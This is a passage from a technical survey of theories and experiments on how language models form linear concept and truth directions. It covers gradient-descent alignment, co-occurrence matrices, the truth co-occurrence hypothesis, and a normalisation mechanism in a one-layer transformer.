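In the model of Jiang and colleagues, this bias comes from tokens that cannot occur. After a context that fixes gender as feminine, the probability of "king" is zero. Softmax never outputs exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the log-odds of "queen" over "king" upwards. After a masculine context, it keeps pushing them downwards. With v for g(queen) − g(king), and f₁ and f₀ for the feminine and masculine context vectors, the relevant part of the loss is approximately

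exp(−v · f₁) + exp(v · f₀)

This is the loss of a linear classifier with weights v that must put f₁ on the positive side and f₀ on the negative side. Many directions of v do this. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on such a loss turns v towards the direction with the widest margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the nearest point. The difference g(woman) − g(man) must separate the same two context vectors, so it turns towards the same direction.

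For example, let f₁ be (2, 1) and f₀ be (−2, 1). The direction with the widest margin is (1, 0). If the two differences start out exactly opposite, gradient descent with very small steps changes them as follows:

| g(queen) − g(king) | g(woman) − g(man) | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 1) | (0, −1) | −1 |
| (1, 0.66) | (1, −0.66) | 0.39 |
| (2, 0.42) | (2, −0.42) | 0.92 |
| (5, 0.10) | (5, −0.10) | 0.999 |

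This does not require any log-odds to match. However, the theorem assumes that the context vectors stay fixed, the contexts determine only the one concept, and training continues forever with a suitable step size. Jiang and colleagues describe this setting as a subproblem of next-token prediction.

In another of their theorems, the context vectors change as well. A simple example is the loss exp(−u · v), where each step adds a multiple of v to u and the same multiple of u to v. The sum u + v therefore grows without changing direction, while u − v shrinks, so both vectors turn towards their sum. In the theorem, the unembedding differences become parallel to one another and to f₁ − f₀. The theorem also assumes that all these vectors start out orthogonal and equal in length, which is roughly true of random vectors in many dimensions. When the vectors are parallel, moving an activation from "masculine"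 to "feminine" also raises the probabilities of feminine words, as steering requires.

With several concepts, the result depends on the contexts used in training. If the model learns only from contexts that fix either the first concept alone or the first two together, the second concept's direction can depend on the value of the first. Training on a wider range of contexts removes this dependence.

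### Tests on simulated text and LLaMA-2

To test the theory, Jiang and colleagues generated random sets of dependent concepts, hid some of the values, and trained a simple model to predict the complete setting. They then measured the average cosine similarity between differences for the same concept:

| Training data | Among unembedding differences | Among context differences | Between the two kinds |
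| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 concepts, all contexts and tokens | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| 10 concepts, at most 50 patterns of hidden values | 0.974 | 0.946 | 0.959 |
| 10 concepts, some contexts and tokens missing | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
| 12 concepts, some contexts and tokens missing | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

The alignment did not require the concepts to be independent, which suggests that matching log-odds are not the main cause. But it weakened, especially among contexts, when some combinations of concepts had no token, as is usual in real language. Jiang and colleagues suggest that too little training, or the additional zero probabilities, may explain the drop.

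In LLaMA-2-7B, unembedding differences for the same concept were partly aligned, and those for different concepts were nearly perpendicular. Context differences were harder to test because few pairs of real sentences differ in exactly one concept. Jiang and colleagues used translated sentences and pairs such as "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak" and the same sentence ending in "heavy". For pairs like this one, the average cosine similarity between the context difference and the unembedding difference was 0.042 when both came from the same pair and 0.011 when they did not. The similarity was higher within the same pair, as predicted, but still very far from 1.

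### The context-by-next-token matrix

Jiang and colleagues start from concepts and derive the geometry, whereas Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, look for concepts in a table of the training data. The table has a row for each token and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the token ever follows the context in the training text, and 0 otherwise. Zhao and Thrampoulidis then subtract each column's average from its entries.

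Here is an invented example with four words and six contexts of the form "The organism that ... is the":

| | can move | grows roots | has fur | has gills | has petals | has acorns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| trout | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| tulip | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| oak | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After centring, the "can move" column is (½, ½, −½, −½) and the "has fur" column is (¾, −¼, −¼, −¼). Singular value decomposition writes the centred matrix as a sum of patterns. Each pattern has one list of numbers for the words, one for the contexts, and a singular value that gives its strength. It does for a rectangular matrix what eigenvectors did for M*. The example has three patterns:

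| Singular value | Values for cat, trout, tulip, oak | What it separates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.73 | ½, ½, −½, −½ | Animals from plants |
| 1 | 0.71, −0.71, 0, 0 | Cat from trout |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0.71, −0.71 | Tulip from oak |

As with M*, each coordinate of a word vector is the word's entry in a pattern times the square root of that pattern's strength. This gives

cat = (0.66, 0.71, 0) and trout = (0.66, −0.71, 0)

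Context vectors follow the same rule, so "can move" is (0.76, 0, 0) and "has fur" is (0.38, 0.71, 0). The dot product of "has fur" is 0.75 with "cat" and −0.25 with "trout", as in the centred matrix. The words "cat" and "trout" share their first coordinate because they can follow the same context, even if they never appear near each other.

The matrix can ignore how often a token follows a context, again because of the zeros. To push the probability of an impossible token towards zero, training has to keep lowering its score relative to the scores of possible tokens. The score differences among possible tokens reflect their frequencies and stay finite, so after enough training, the part of the vectors that produces the growing gap mostly determines their directions.

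This result comes from earlier work by Zhao and other colleagues, and it requires strong assumptions. The context vectors must be free to take any values, and the model must have at least as many dimensions as tokens and be trained almost to the limit. Real models have far fewer dimensions than tokens. The centred matrix also only approximates the exact solution. Zhao and colleagues proved this in symmetric cases and supported it with experiments in others.

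Zhao and Thrampoulidis add that training learns the strongest patterns first. With a squared-error loss and small initial weights, the model learns each pattern rather suddenly, at a time inversely proportional to the pattern's singular value. In the example, the model would separate animals from plants in about 58% of the time it takes to separate "cat" from "trout". They have not proved this for the loss that language models use. However, in a two-layer transformer trained with that loss on a small dataset of this kind, broad classes such as animals emerged by epoch 20 (20 passes through the data), and finer ones, such as "lives in water", between epochs 40 and 200.

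A singular vector does not necessarily represent a recognisable concept. Zhao and Thrampoulidis found that most individual vectors were uninterpretable in data from children's stories and Wikipedia. They obtained recognisable groups, such as past-tense verbs and months, only by combining the signs of five to seven vectors.

This matrix does not reliably separate true completions from false ones. If the training text includes both "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the entries for Canberra and Sydney are both 1. The two completions differ in frequency, but frequency affects only the part of the vectors that stays finite. The theory therefore describes which tokens can follow a context much better than which completions are true.

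### When two concepts interact

Jiang and colleagues' theorems on gradient descent predict that alignment eventually becomes perfect. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive a condition for this by solving exactly how a simpler network learns, a two-layer linear network with a squared-error loss. The data vary in two binary properties, such as shape and colour. They define α as the cosine similarity between the square–circle difference among red objects and the same difference among blue ones. If shape has a single direction, α is 1.

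Anything that depends on two binary properties is a sum of four parts: a constant, a shape part, a colour part, and an interaction part that depends on the product of the two. If ν is the strength of the interaction part divided by that of the shape part, then

α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

The same formula applies to truth and polarity. The shape part becomes the general truth direction t_G, the interaction part becomes t_P, and ν is |t_P|² / |t_G|². In the earlier example with Paris, ν was 2.25, which gives an α of −0.38 between the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements.

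At the end of training, Yang and colleagues find that

α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

where ν_x describes the network's inputs and ν_y the targets it learns to predict. Alignment is perfect if either of them has no interaction part. If both ratios are 0.25, α is 0.6. When people label data by shape and colour, ν_y can be zero. In next-token prediction, however, the target is a token drawn from a distribution, so Yang and colleagues expect that ν_y may not be negligible.

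This condition is demanding for truth because the interaction part is stronger than truth in the early layers. If it were 100 times as strong, ν_y would have to be below 0.01 for α to be positive. If truth were absent from the inputs, a linear network could never learn it, because each part grows at a rate proportional to its strength in the inputs. The theory can therefore apply only after the non-linear step described earlier.

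Yang and colleagues also solve deeper linear networks, where α changes steadily from its value in the inputs to its value in the last layer. If it starts at −0.6 and ends at 0.6, it passes through zero halfway. This resembles the transition that Poulis and colleagues observed in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although several of the theory's assumptions don't hold for transformers.

Alignment also depends on training time. With very small initial weights, α can stay close to 1 for a long time before falling to its final value, so a model may be better aligned than the formula predicts. Two common kinds of non-linear step reduce alignment, at least in very wide networks. To test this, Yang and colleagues removed one such step just before the final activations of Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model. Alignment improved for all 18 translation concepts they examined, but probe accuracy on new words rose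 by only about one percentage point.

### Which relations are linear in trained models

The theories predict linear structure under idealised conditions, but trained models represent only some relations linearly. A relation such as "is the capital of" is linear if a linear function of the subject's activation gives the object. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied how linearity depends on the training text in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of the results, relations in GPT-J and OLMo-7B had linear representations when their subjects and objects often appeared together, as country and capital do. Merullo and colleagues found none for relations with low co-occurrence, such as company and chief executive.

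This is direct evidence that co-occurrence and linearity are correlated in language models, but it does not separate the effect of frequency from other differences between the relations. For example, companies change chief executives more often than countries change capitals.

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested whether linearity affects what a model can learn next. They used 11 open models with roughly 2 to 27 billion parameters and 70 relations, such as the one between a place and its continent. For each relation, they replaced the answers with arbitrary words, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tuned (further trained) the model on statements from an imaginary novel in which the emblem of Paris is the crab. The prompts never mentioned continents. Finally, they checked whether the model would also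 assign the crab to Munich, which was not in the fine-tuning data.

Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze measured how well a linear probe could read the original answer (Europe) from the subject's activation. They also measured how often the model could recall that answer. Across relations, the correlations with success on new subjects were as follows:

| Predictor | Correlation with success, range over 11 models |
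| --- | --- |
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear readability, controlling for recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Linear readability, controlling for recall, numbers of subjects and answers, and subject frequency | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall, controlling for linear readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

So a model can store a fact without being able to make further use of it. The errors followed a similar pattern. Of the fine-tuned models' mistakes, 21.5% were among the probe's three top-ranked answers for the subject, compared with 8.8% when Mehri and Schütze shuffled the mistakes among subjects. The original model's own top three answers accounted for 11.5% of the mistakes, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

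Some of this correlation is expected because the probe and the fine-tuned model both learn to sort places into groups from the same subjects, and both then have to sort new places. But fine-tuning could change all the model's weights, while the probe could use only 16 dimensions of one layer's activations. The close match suggests that fine-tuning mostly builds on structure that is already linear. The experiment did not change linearity, so it cannot show that linearity causes the generalization. The frequency control also counts only how often subjects appear in text, not how often they appear with their answers.

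These results concern whether a model can connect "Paris" to "Europe". A truth direction depends on this connection, because without it the model has no basis for judging "Paris is in Europe". However, the connection alone does not represent whether that statement is true.

### Where truth departs from the theory

In Jiang and colleagues' model, the next token reveals the value of every concept. This works for gender, since "queen" is always feminine. But "Paris" is correct after "The capital of France is" and wrong after "The capital of Italy is". Because truth depends on both the context and the token, no two tokens differ only in truth, and there is no set of unembedding differences that could become parallel.

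An exception is a prompt that asks the model to label a statement TRUE or FALSE. These labels differ in the required way, so the theory predicts that the last activation will vary along g(TRUE) − g(FALSE). This prediction fits the earlier explanation of why adding a question and "Answer:" changes the truth direction, but it cannot explain the truth direction after a statement alone.

Lee and colleagues point out that the theory also covers only the last layer, because that is the only layer where the model compares activations directly with unembeddings. Researchers usually find truth directions in the middle layers.

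The token after a bare statement often begins a new sentence, and nearly any token that can follow a true statement can also follow a false one. Truth therefore creates few of the zero probabilities that drive alignment in these theories. Representing truth can reduce a model's loss only if some continuations are more likely after true statements than after false ones.

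## Why word-pair counts are not enough, and the truth co-occurrence hypothesis

Word vectors built from co-occurrence counts have a direction for gender and arrange the months in a circle. Truth depends on how the words in a statement are paired, so we cannot find a direction for it by just adding up the vectors of those words.

### Why adding up words fails

Suppose a statement's score is one number for its subject plus one for its attribute:

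score(x, y) = a(x) + b(y)

A linear probe on summed word vectors has this form, because w · (v_x + v_y) equals w · v_x + w · v_y. Now take the true statements "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Italy", and swap the countries to get two false ones. The total scores are

true: a(Paris) + b(France) + a(Rome) + b(Italy)

false: a(Paris) + b(Italy) + a(Rome) + b(France)

These are the same four numbers, so the totals are equal. If both true statements scored above some threshold and both false ones below it, the true total would be larger. So no threshold can separate the true statements from the false ones, for any a and b and any number of word-vector dimensions. A mass-mean probe would subtract two identical averages and get a zero vector.

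### Why word association is not truth

A score that depends on the pair, such as pointwise mutual information, avoids this problem. Word2vec approximates this score by multiplying the numbers in two vectors instead of adding them. The score is generally higher for true pairs, since people mention Paris together with France more often than chance predicts, and Paris together with Italy less so.

However, PMI counts every co-occurrence the same way, whatever the text says about the two words. Each time someone writes that Sydney is not the capital of Australia, the association between "Sydney" and "capital of Australia" gets stronger.

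Negation causes a more systematic failure. *Represented but misread* (2026) gives the examples "The city of Bokaro is in India" and "The city of Bokaro is not in China" from Marks and Tegmark's datasets. Both are true, but the second pairs a city with a country it has little connection to, so PMI would score it as false. Similarly, probes trained on "likely" text did worse than chance on negated statements, and the polarity-dependent direction in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* ranks false negated statements above true ones.

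Adding a number for the word "not" doesn't help. Let h be the high association between Bokaro and India, l the low one between Bokaro and China, and c the contribution of "not":

| Statement | Label | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bokaro is in India | true | h |
| Bokaro is not in China | true | l + c |
| Bokaro is in China | false | l |
| Bokaro is not in India | false | h + c |

The true and false statements have the same total, h + l + c, so the argument about Paris and Rome applies again. As in the earlier sentences about Paris, "not" has to multiply the association rather than add to it.

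A transformer has non-linear steps, so it could in principle do both multiplications. But word-pair counts do not explain why training would make it do so, because representing truth lowers the loss only if the text that follows true statements tends to differ from the text that follows false ones.

### The truth co-occurrence hypothesis

Ravfogel and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) propose that this difference comes from whether neighbouring statements are true. If false statements tend to appear near other false ones, a model that recognises one falsehood should predict more. In their example, a text calls the moon landing a hoax and then says that the Earth is flat. A model that recognises the first claim as false can give "flat" a higher probability.

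This example is not ideal, because the two conspiracy theories often come up together. A model could learn to predict "flat" after "hoax" from word co-occurrence alone, without representing truth. A proper test of the hypothesis needs statements on unrelated topics whose only connection is that they are both true or both false. Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial data, described below, has this property.

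### Personas

An earlier explanation also starts from the fact that some writers are more reliable than others. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando et al., 2023) assumes that the training text comes from many "agents", such as the BBC, each with its own beliefs and style. If truthful agents share features, a model can group them into a truthful "persona". It can then infer from the context which persona is writing and continue the text accordingly.

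Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, an early chat model based on LLaMA. They trained a linear probe on Alpaca's activations over TruthfulQA questions, and it predicted better than chance whether Alpaca's answers would be truthful. Its best F1 score, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives, was about 65%. Alpaca had not yet generated any of its answer, so the probe must have used something about the question, such as its style or a false assumption.

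They also fine-tuned Alpaca on true or false answers to some of the questions and tested it on others that concerned unrelated facts:

| Fine-tuning data | Truthful answers, automatic judge | Truthful answers, human judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39% | 32% |
| True answers | 74% | 58% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% |
| TriviaQA (ordinary questions) | 24% | 15% |

The true answers could not have taught Alpaca the facts it needed for the test questions, so Joshi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on them made it adopt a truthful persona. Alpaca may instead have learned habits that suit TruthfulQA, where "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, fine-tuning on true answers raised the share of truthful answers from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on false answers had a clearer effect, lowering the share to 31%.

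Joshi and colleagues' most direct evidence about training data comes from artificial arithmetic. Every equation begins with the name of the agent that wrote it, and each operator has a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. In one dataset, two agents nearly always used the true meanings and two nearly always used the false ones. In another, each agent was truthful about different operators. The researchers trained small transformers on each dataset, then trained probes to predict whether a model's answer would be truthful and tested the probes on new operators. The probes did better, and their results varied less, with the first dataset. In a similar experiment, models could infer how a consistently truthful agent would use an operator that the agent had never used in training, but only if other agents were consistently truthful too. The results therefore depended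 on how true equations were grouped by agent, not merely on whether the data contained them.

Ravfogel and colleagues say that their account, unlike the persona hypothesis, does not need true and false assertions to differ in wording. This describes the persona hypothesis too narrowly, since Joshi and colleagues leave open which features the agents share and mention agreement on facts as well as formality. The two accounts differ more clearly in their artificial data. In Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic data, the model can infer what to expect from the agent's name without checking any equation. Ravfogel and colleagues' data contains no agent names, so a model can tell that a text is unreliable only by recognising a wrong attribute.

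Models can learn to use names. *Taken out of context* (2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of chatbots from two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, and on other documents that agreed with one source more often. The models learned to give the more reliable source's answers. But names and style cannot explain the truth directions found in bare statements. "The city of Chicago is in Canada" names no author and is worded like the true statements in its dataset. A persona could explain such a direction only if the model inferred the persona from the statement's content, which is very close to what Ravfogel and colleagues propose.

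Plausibility is harder to rule out than style. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt contains obviously true and obviously false claims, and the model must then judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. During training, the models switched back and forth between following what is true and following what sounds true, rather than improving steadily. So even if reliable and unreliable texts differ, a model may learn to track the plausibility of their claims.

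### How much a truth bit is worth

Each text in Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial data has the form

x y x′ y′

where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are attributes. For example, x could be "the capital of France" and y "Paris", while x′ is "Churchill's nationality" and y′ is "British". With probability ρ, both subjects come with their correct attributes, and otherwise the program draws both attributes at random from the full list. A variable T, the truth bit, is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The subjects are independent of each other, so the topic of the first statement gives no information about the second.

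How much does knowing T help a model predict y′? Suppose there are A attributes and the model has memorised the correct one for every subject. If it ignores T, its best prediction gives the correct attribute a probability of

α = ρ + (1 − ρ)/A

and each of the others β = (1 − ρ)/A. Its average loss is then

L(without T) = −α log α − (A − 1) β log β

If it knows T, it can predict y′ with certainty when T is 1, for a loss of 0. When T is 0, all attributes are equally likely and the loss is log A. The average is

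L(with T) = (1 − ρ) log A

As A grows, α approaches ρ, and the second term of L(without T) approaches (1 − ρ)[log A − log(1 − ρ)]. The terms with log A cancel when we subtract, leaving a saving of

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

This is the binary entropy of ρ, the average amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question where "yes" has probability ρ. With base-2 logarithms, the saving is in bits:

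| Truth rate ρ | Saving on a true text | Saving on a false text | Average saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 6.64 | 0.081 |
| 0.999 | 0.0014 | 9.97 | 0.011 |

When 99% of texts are true, more than four fifths of the average reduction in loss from using T comes from the 1% that are false. A model that ignores T assigns a very high probability to the correct attribute, so its loss is large whenever the text gives another one. As false texts become rarer, the reduction on each one grows, but the average reduction shrinks.

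The model is not given T, so it has to infer it by checking whether y is the correct attribute for x. This check is almost perfect when there are many attributes, because a random y is correct with probability only 1/A, but it is much less useful when there are few. With two attributes and ρ = 0.5, knowing T would save 0.31 bits, but checking the first statement would save only 0.07, because half of all random attributes would be correct.

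As Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge, real errors are not uniformly random. People repeat popular misconceptions far more often than arbitrary falsehoods. If every false text about a subject gave the same wrong answer, the loss would be H₂(ρ) without T and 0 with it, so the saving would be the same as with random errors. But the correct answer would then be the most common only if ρ were above 0.5, whereas with random errors and 512 attributes it is by far the most common even when only 10% of texts are true.

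A more important simplification is that the two statements in a text always share the same T. Real documents mix true and false statements, so one false statement is weaker evidence that the next is false. The saving in real text depends on how strongly false statements cluster.

### The evidence from MAVEN-FACT

To measure clustering in real text, Ravfogel and colleagues used a dataset in which annotators had labeled whether the events mentioned in a document happened. They kept only the labels that expressed certainty, which left 71,274 events in 2,913 documents, and obtained the following figures:

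| Measure | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Share of events labeled "certain-false" | 2.09% |
| Pairs from the same document that are both certain-false, expected by chance | 0.044% |
| Pairs from the same document that are both certain-false, observed | 0.090% |
| Clustering ratio | 1.23 |

The clustering ratio compares how much the certain-false share varies between documents with how much it would vary if the labels were independent. A value of 1 would mean no clustering. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that false assertions tend to appear in the same articles.

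This clustering is weak. If one event in a document is certain-false, the probability that another is too rises from 2.1% to 4.3%, a correlation of about 0.02. If these events behaved like the statements in the artificial data, knowing one earlier label would reduce a model's loss on the next label by about 0.0003 bits. If all events in a document shared the same label, the reduction would be 0.15 bits, about 500 times as much. A model could reduce its loss further by combining many earlier statements, but the average document contains only about 0.5 certain-false events.

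The more serious problem is that the label "certain-false" applies to events, not to sentences. *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an event that is "certain not to happen or have happened". The annotators had to rely only on the text, not on outside knowledge. In one example, a driver brakes but is unable to stop in time. The event "stop" gets this label because it did not happen, yet the sentence about it may be true. Conversely, if an article wrongly reports that a battle took place, the annotators should label the battle as certain to have happened.

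The figures therefore show that events a text denies tend to cluster, but they are not evidence that false assertions do. Denied events could cluster for reasons unrelated to reliability. An article about a failed rescue will mention several things that did not happen, and a single "not" can apply to several verbs. The annotation rules may add to the effect, because under one of them, if an event did not happen, its preconditions did not happen either, even though a precondition can occur without the event that normally follows.

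Filtering out uncertain labels also removes many of the statements most relevant to the hypothesis. When a document attributes a claim to one of the people in it, annotators are generally supposed to label the event as merely possible, so disputed claims are not counted. The documents are also poorly suited to finding differences between reliable and unreliable writers, because they come from a single edited encyclopedia. Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news articles, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), who supplied them in *MAVEN*, say they come from Wikipedia.

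### Looking for false claims that cluster

A proper test needs documents that each contain several claims, with labels for whether each claim is actually true. *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (Wührl, Menchaca Resendiz and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to this. Two annotators checked 1,448 medical claims from 572 tweets against published research. They found at least partial support for 62.4% of the claims and evidence against 6.7%, and could not verify the remaining 30.9%.

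In tweets with more than one claim, supported claims mostly appeared with other supported claims. Refuted claims very rarely appeared together, and more often appeared with supported or unverifiable ones. Wührl and colleagues conclude that medical tweets tend to mix claims of different veracity. They did not compare the counts with chance, so this finding does not necessarily contradict the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. If 6.7% of claims are refuted and errors are independent, only about 0.45% of pairs would consist of two refuted claims. Such pairs could be several times as common as that and still be very rare.

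Longer documents would give more pairs. *Monant Medical Misinformation Dataset* (Srba, Pecher and colleagues, 2022) matches about 317,000 medical articles and blog posts from 207 sources with about 3,500 claims that fact-checkers had already rated. It records whether an article contains a claim and whether the article supports or rejects that claim, so one could count how often articles support several false claims. However, people labeled only 573 of these matches, and a program predicted the other 51,000 or so. Srba and colleagues also note that many other datasets label an article by its publisher's reputation. Measuring clustering with such labels would be circular, because every article from the same publisher gets the same label.

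Fact-checkers also do not choose claims at random. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) analyses 214,646 fact-checked claims from around the world. Fact-checkers rated more than 75% of them false or misleading, probably because they spend their limited time on doubtful claims. A dataset built from their ratings can therefore show how disputed claims cluster, but not how often ordinary statements are false or how often both statements in a pair would be false by chance.

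In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, a Google project, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) used 2.8 billion facts that programs had extracted from the web to estimate the trustworthiness of 119 million pages. They defined a trustworthy page as one with few false facts, and their model was designed to separate a page's own errors from extraction mistakes. Extracted facts are more suitable material, and nearly the right unit of measurement, because they resemble the subject–attribute pairs in the artificial data.

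Differences in accuracy between pages translate directly into clustering. Let e be a page's error rate, and suppose that errors within a page are otherwise independent. The probability that two statements from the same page are both false is then the average of e², which equals

(average of e)² + (variance of e)

The first term is the value expected by chance, so any variation in accuracy makes false statements cluster. Since some sources are clearly more reliable than others, the truth co-occurrence hypothesis is almost certainly correct in this weak sense. It is still uncertain whether the clustering is strong enough to matter for training.

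Suppose that 90% of pages have an error rate of 1% and the other 10% have an error rate of 20%. Two statements from the same page are then both false nearly five times as often as they would be if errors were independent. But knowing whether one earlier statement is true reduces uncertainty about the next by only about 0.005 bits, because most statements are true even on the unreliable pages. Once a model has read enough to tell which kind of page it is on, the reduction rises to about 0.044 bits per statement. If each page were entirely true or entirely false, with the same overall error rate, the reduction would be 0.19 bits. In realistic text, a model would get most of the benefit by accumulating evidence over a long passage, whereas in the artificial texts it can learn almost everything from one statement.

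## How a one-layer transformer builds a truth direction

Knowing whether the first statement in a text is true helps a model predict the second one. But a weighted sum of separate contributions from a subject and an attribute cannot show whether the two match, so a transformer needs a non-linear step. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a transformer small enough for them to interpret all its weights, in order to find out which step it uses. They found that normalisation, which rescales an activation to a fixed length, is a sufficient non-linear step.

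### One slot per token

The training texts have the form x y x′ y′ described earlier. Both attributes are correct in a share ρ of the texts and random in the rest. The simplified model has N subjects and N attributes, and each attribute is correct for exactly one subject. The correct attribute of subject x is denoted g(x).

Each activation has 4N + 3 slots, each holding one number. Every subject and attribute has an input slot, which holds a 1 when the model reads that token, and an output slot, which holds the token's score when the model predicts the next token. The other three slots mark the position in the text. The vector e_x has a 1 in x's input slot and 0 everywhere else. The vectors u_y and p_t are defined the same way for y's output slot and position t's slot. These one-hot vectors are all at right angles to one another.

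The model has a single attention layer and no feed-forward network. After reading t tokens z₁ to z_t, it computes

activation = e_z(t) + p_t + (1/t) × [sum over s from 1 to t of W(e_z(s) + p_s)]

Training changes only the value matrix W, which determines what each token contributes. Attention is uniform, so every token read so far has the same weight. The model then divides the activation by its length, takes the scores from the output slots, multiplies them by a constant (the square root of 4N + 3) and applies softmax.

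### What the value matrix learns

Ravfogel and colleagues trained W from zero with 20 subjects, 20 attributes and ρ = 0.8, and clear blocks appeared in the matrix. In the table below, s is the subject that attribute y belongs to, and α₁, α₂, β₁ and β₂ are positive numbers.

| Token | Contribution | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject x | −α₁e_x + β₁u_g(x) | Raises the score of x's correct attribute and subtracts from x's input slot |
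| Attribute y | α₂e_s − β₂u_y | Adds to the input slot of the subject that y belongs to and lowers y's own score |

The position vectors also raise the scores of all attributes and lower those of all subjects, or the reverse, which helps the model predict the right kind of token.

The term β₁u_g(x) is an associative memory that returns "Paris" when the model reads "the capital of France". It and the position block appeared first in training, followed by −α₁e_x and −β₂u_y, and then α₂e_s. The three later terms have no obvious use for recalling facts, but their effect becomes clear when the model adds the contributions of a subject and an attribute.

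### How true pairs cancel

A token that attends to both x and y receives a multiple of

W(e_x + e_y) = −α₁e_x + α₂e_s + β₁u_g(x) − β₂u_y

If y is the correct attribute, then s is x and g(x) is y, so the first two terms fall in one slot and the last two in another. The two terms in each slot have opposite signs, so they at least partly cancel. Otherwise the four terms fall in different slots and nothing cancels. The squared length of the sum is therefore smaller for a true pair by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

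In this example, all four coefficients are 1. Each vector below lists the values in the input slots for the capitals of France and Italy, then those in the output slots for Paris and Rome.

| Statement | From the subject | From the attribute | Sum | Squared length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital of France, Paris | (−1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Capital of Italy, Rome | (0, −1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
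| Capital of France, Rome | (−1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, −1) | (−1, 1, 1, −1) | 4 |
| Capital of Italy, Paris | (0, −1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, −1, 0) | (1, −1, −1, 1) | 4 |

The sum contains what the model expected minus what it read, so it is zero when the two agree.

However, a linear probe can't use this difference in length yet. The two false sums are opposites, so their average is zero, like that of the true statements, and a mass-mean probe can't separate the two groups. Other linear probes fail too, because the activation is still one vector for the subject plus one for the attribute, so the earlier argument about swapping countries applies.

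### How normalisation makes the difference linear

The full activation over the attribute y also contains e_y and p₂, each of length 1. Attention averages over two tokens, so the activation contains half of the sum in the table. (This assumes that the contributions of the first two position vectors cancel.) Its squared length is then

true pair: 1 + 1 + 0 = 2

false pair: 1 + 1 + 4/4 = 3

Before normalisation, the slot for position 2 holds a 1 whether the statement is true or false. Dividing by the vector's length changes this to 1/√2, or 0.71, for a true statement and 1/√3, or 0.58, for a false one. A probe that uses only this slot, with a threshold of about 0.64, separates them perfectly.

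A two-dimensional example shows how normalisation can make true and false statements linearly separable. Suppose that true statements are at (1, 0) and false ones are at (1, 2) and (1, −2). No straight line can separate the true point from both false points, because the true point lies halfway between them. Scaling all three points to length 1 leaves the true one at (1, 0) but moves the false ones to (0.45, 0.89) and (0.45, −0.89), and a vertical line now separates them. This requires a component that is the same in every activation before scaling, which is the first coordinate in this example and the position vector in the transformer. *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (2024) shows more generally that normalisation between linear steps can separate classes that no linear classifier can.

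Ravfogel and colleagues' Theorem 2 states both halves of this argument for any W with the blocks described above:

- Without normalisation, no linear classifier separates true from false pairs at the attribute y.
- With normalisation, one does, provided that α₁α₂ + β₁β₂ is not zero.

The proof of the first half works for any coefficients. For the second half, suppose that α₁ = α₂ = α and β₁ = β₂ = β, and that the position contributions cancel. The margin, or distance from the boundary to the nearest activations, is then at least

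(1 / 2√2) × [1 − 1/√(1 + (α² + β²)/4)]

With all the coefficients set to 1, this is 0.065. The published formula lacks the division by 4 because the proof drops the factor of one half from attention. The proofs also omit a few other constants. The numbers here include them, and they don't change any sign or conclusion.

The separating slot is the same for every fact, so a probe trained on capitals would also work on nationalities if the model has memorised them. This would explain why one direction can cover many topics. Statements with unfamiliar names should look true if W contributes nothing for either the subject or the attribute, because the sum is then zero. The two-class probes that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested did often classify statements about invented places confidently, although that could have other causes.

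The training texts contain no negation, so the model computes only whether a subject and an attribute belong together. Bürger and colleagues' polarity-dependent direction also seems to track this. In principle, normalisation in a later layer could supply the further step needed to handle "not", but this model provides no test of that.

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) also provides some evidence against a difference in length in larger models. In three pretrained models with 1.6 to 13 billion parameters, adding a right or a wrong answer moved the activation by nearly the same distance (within 3%) but in different directions.

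### A sharper prediction after a true statement

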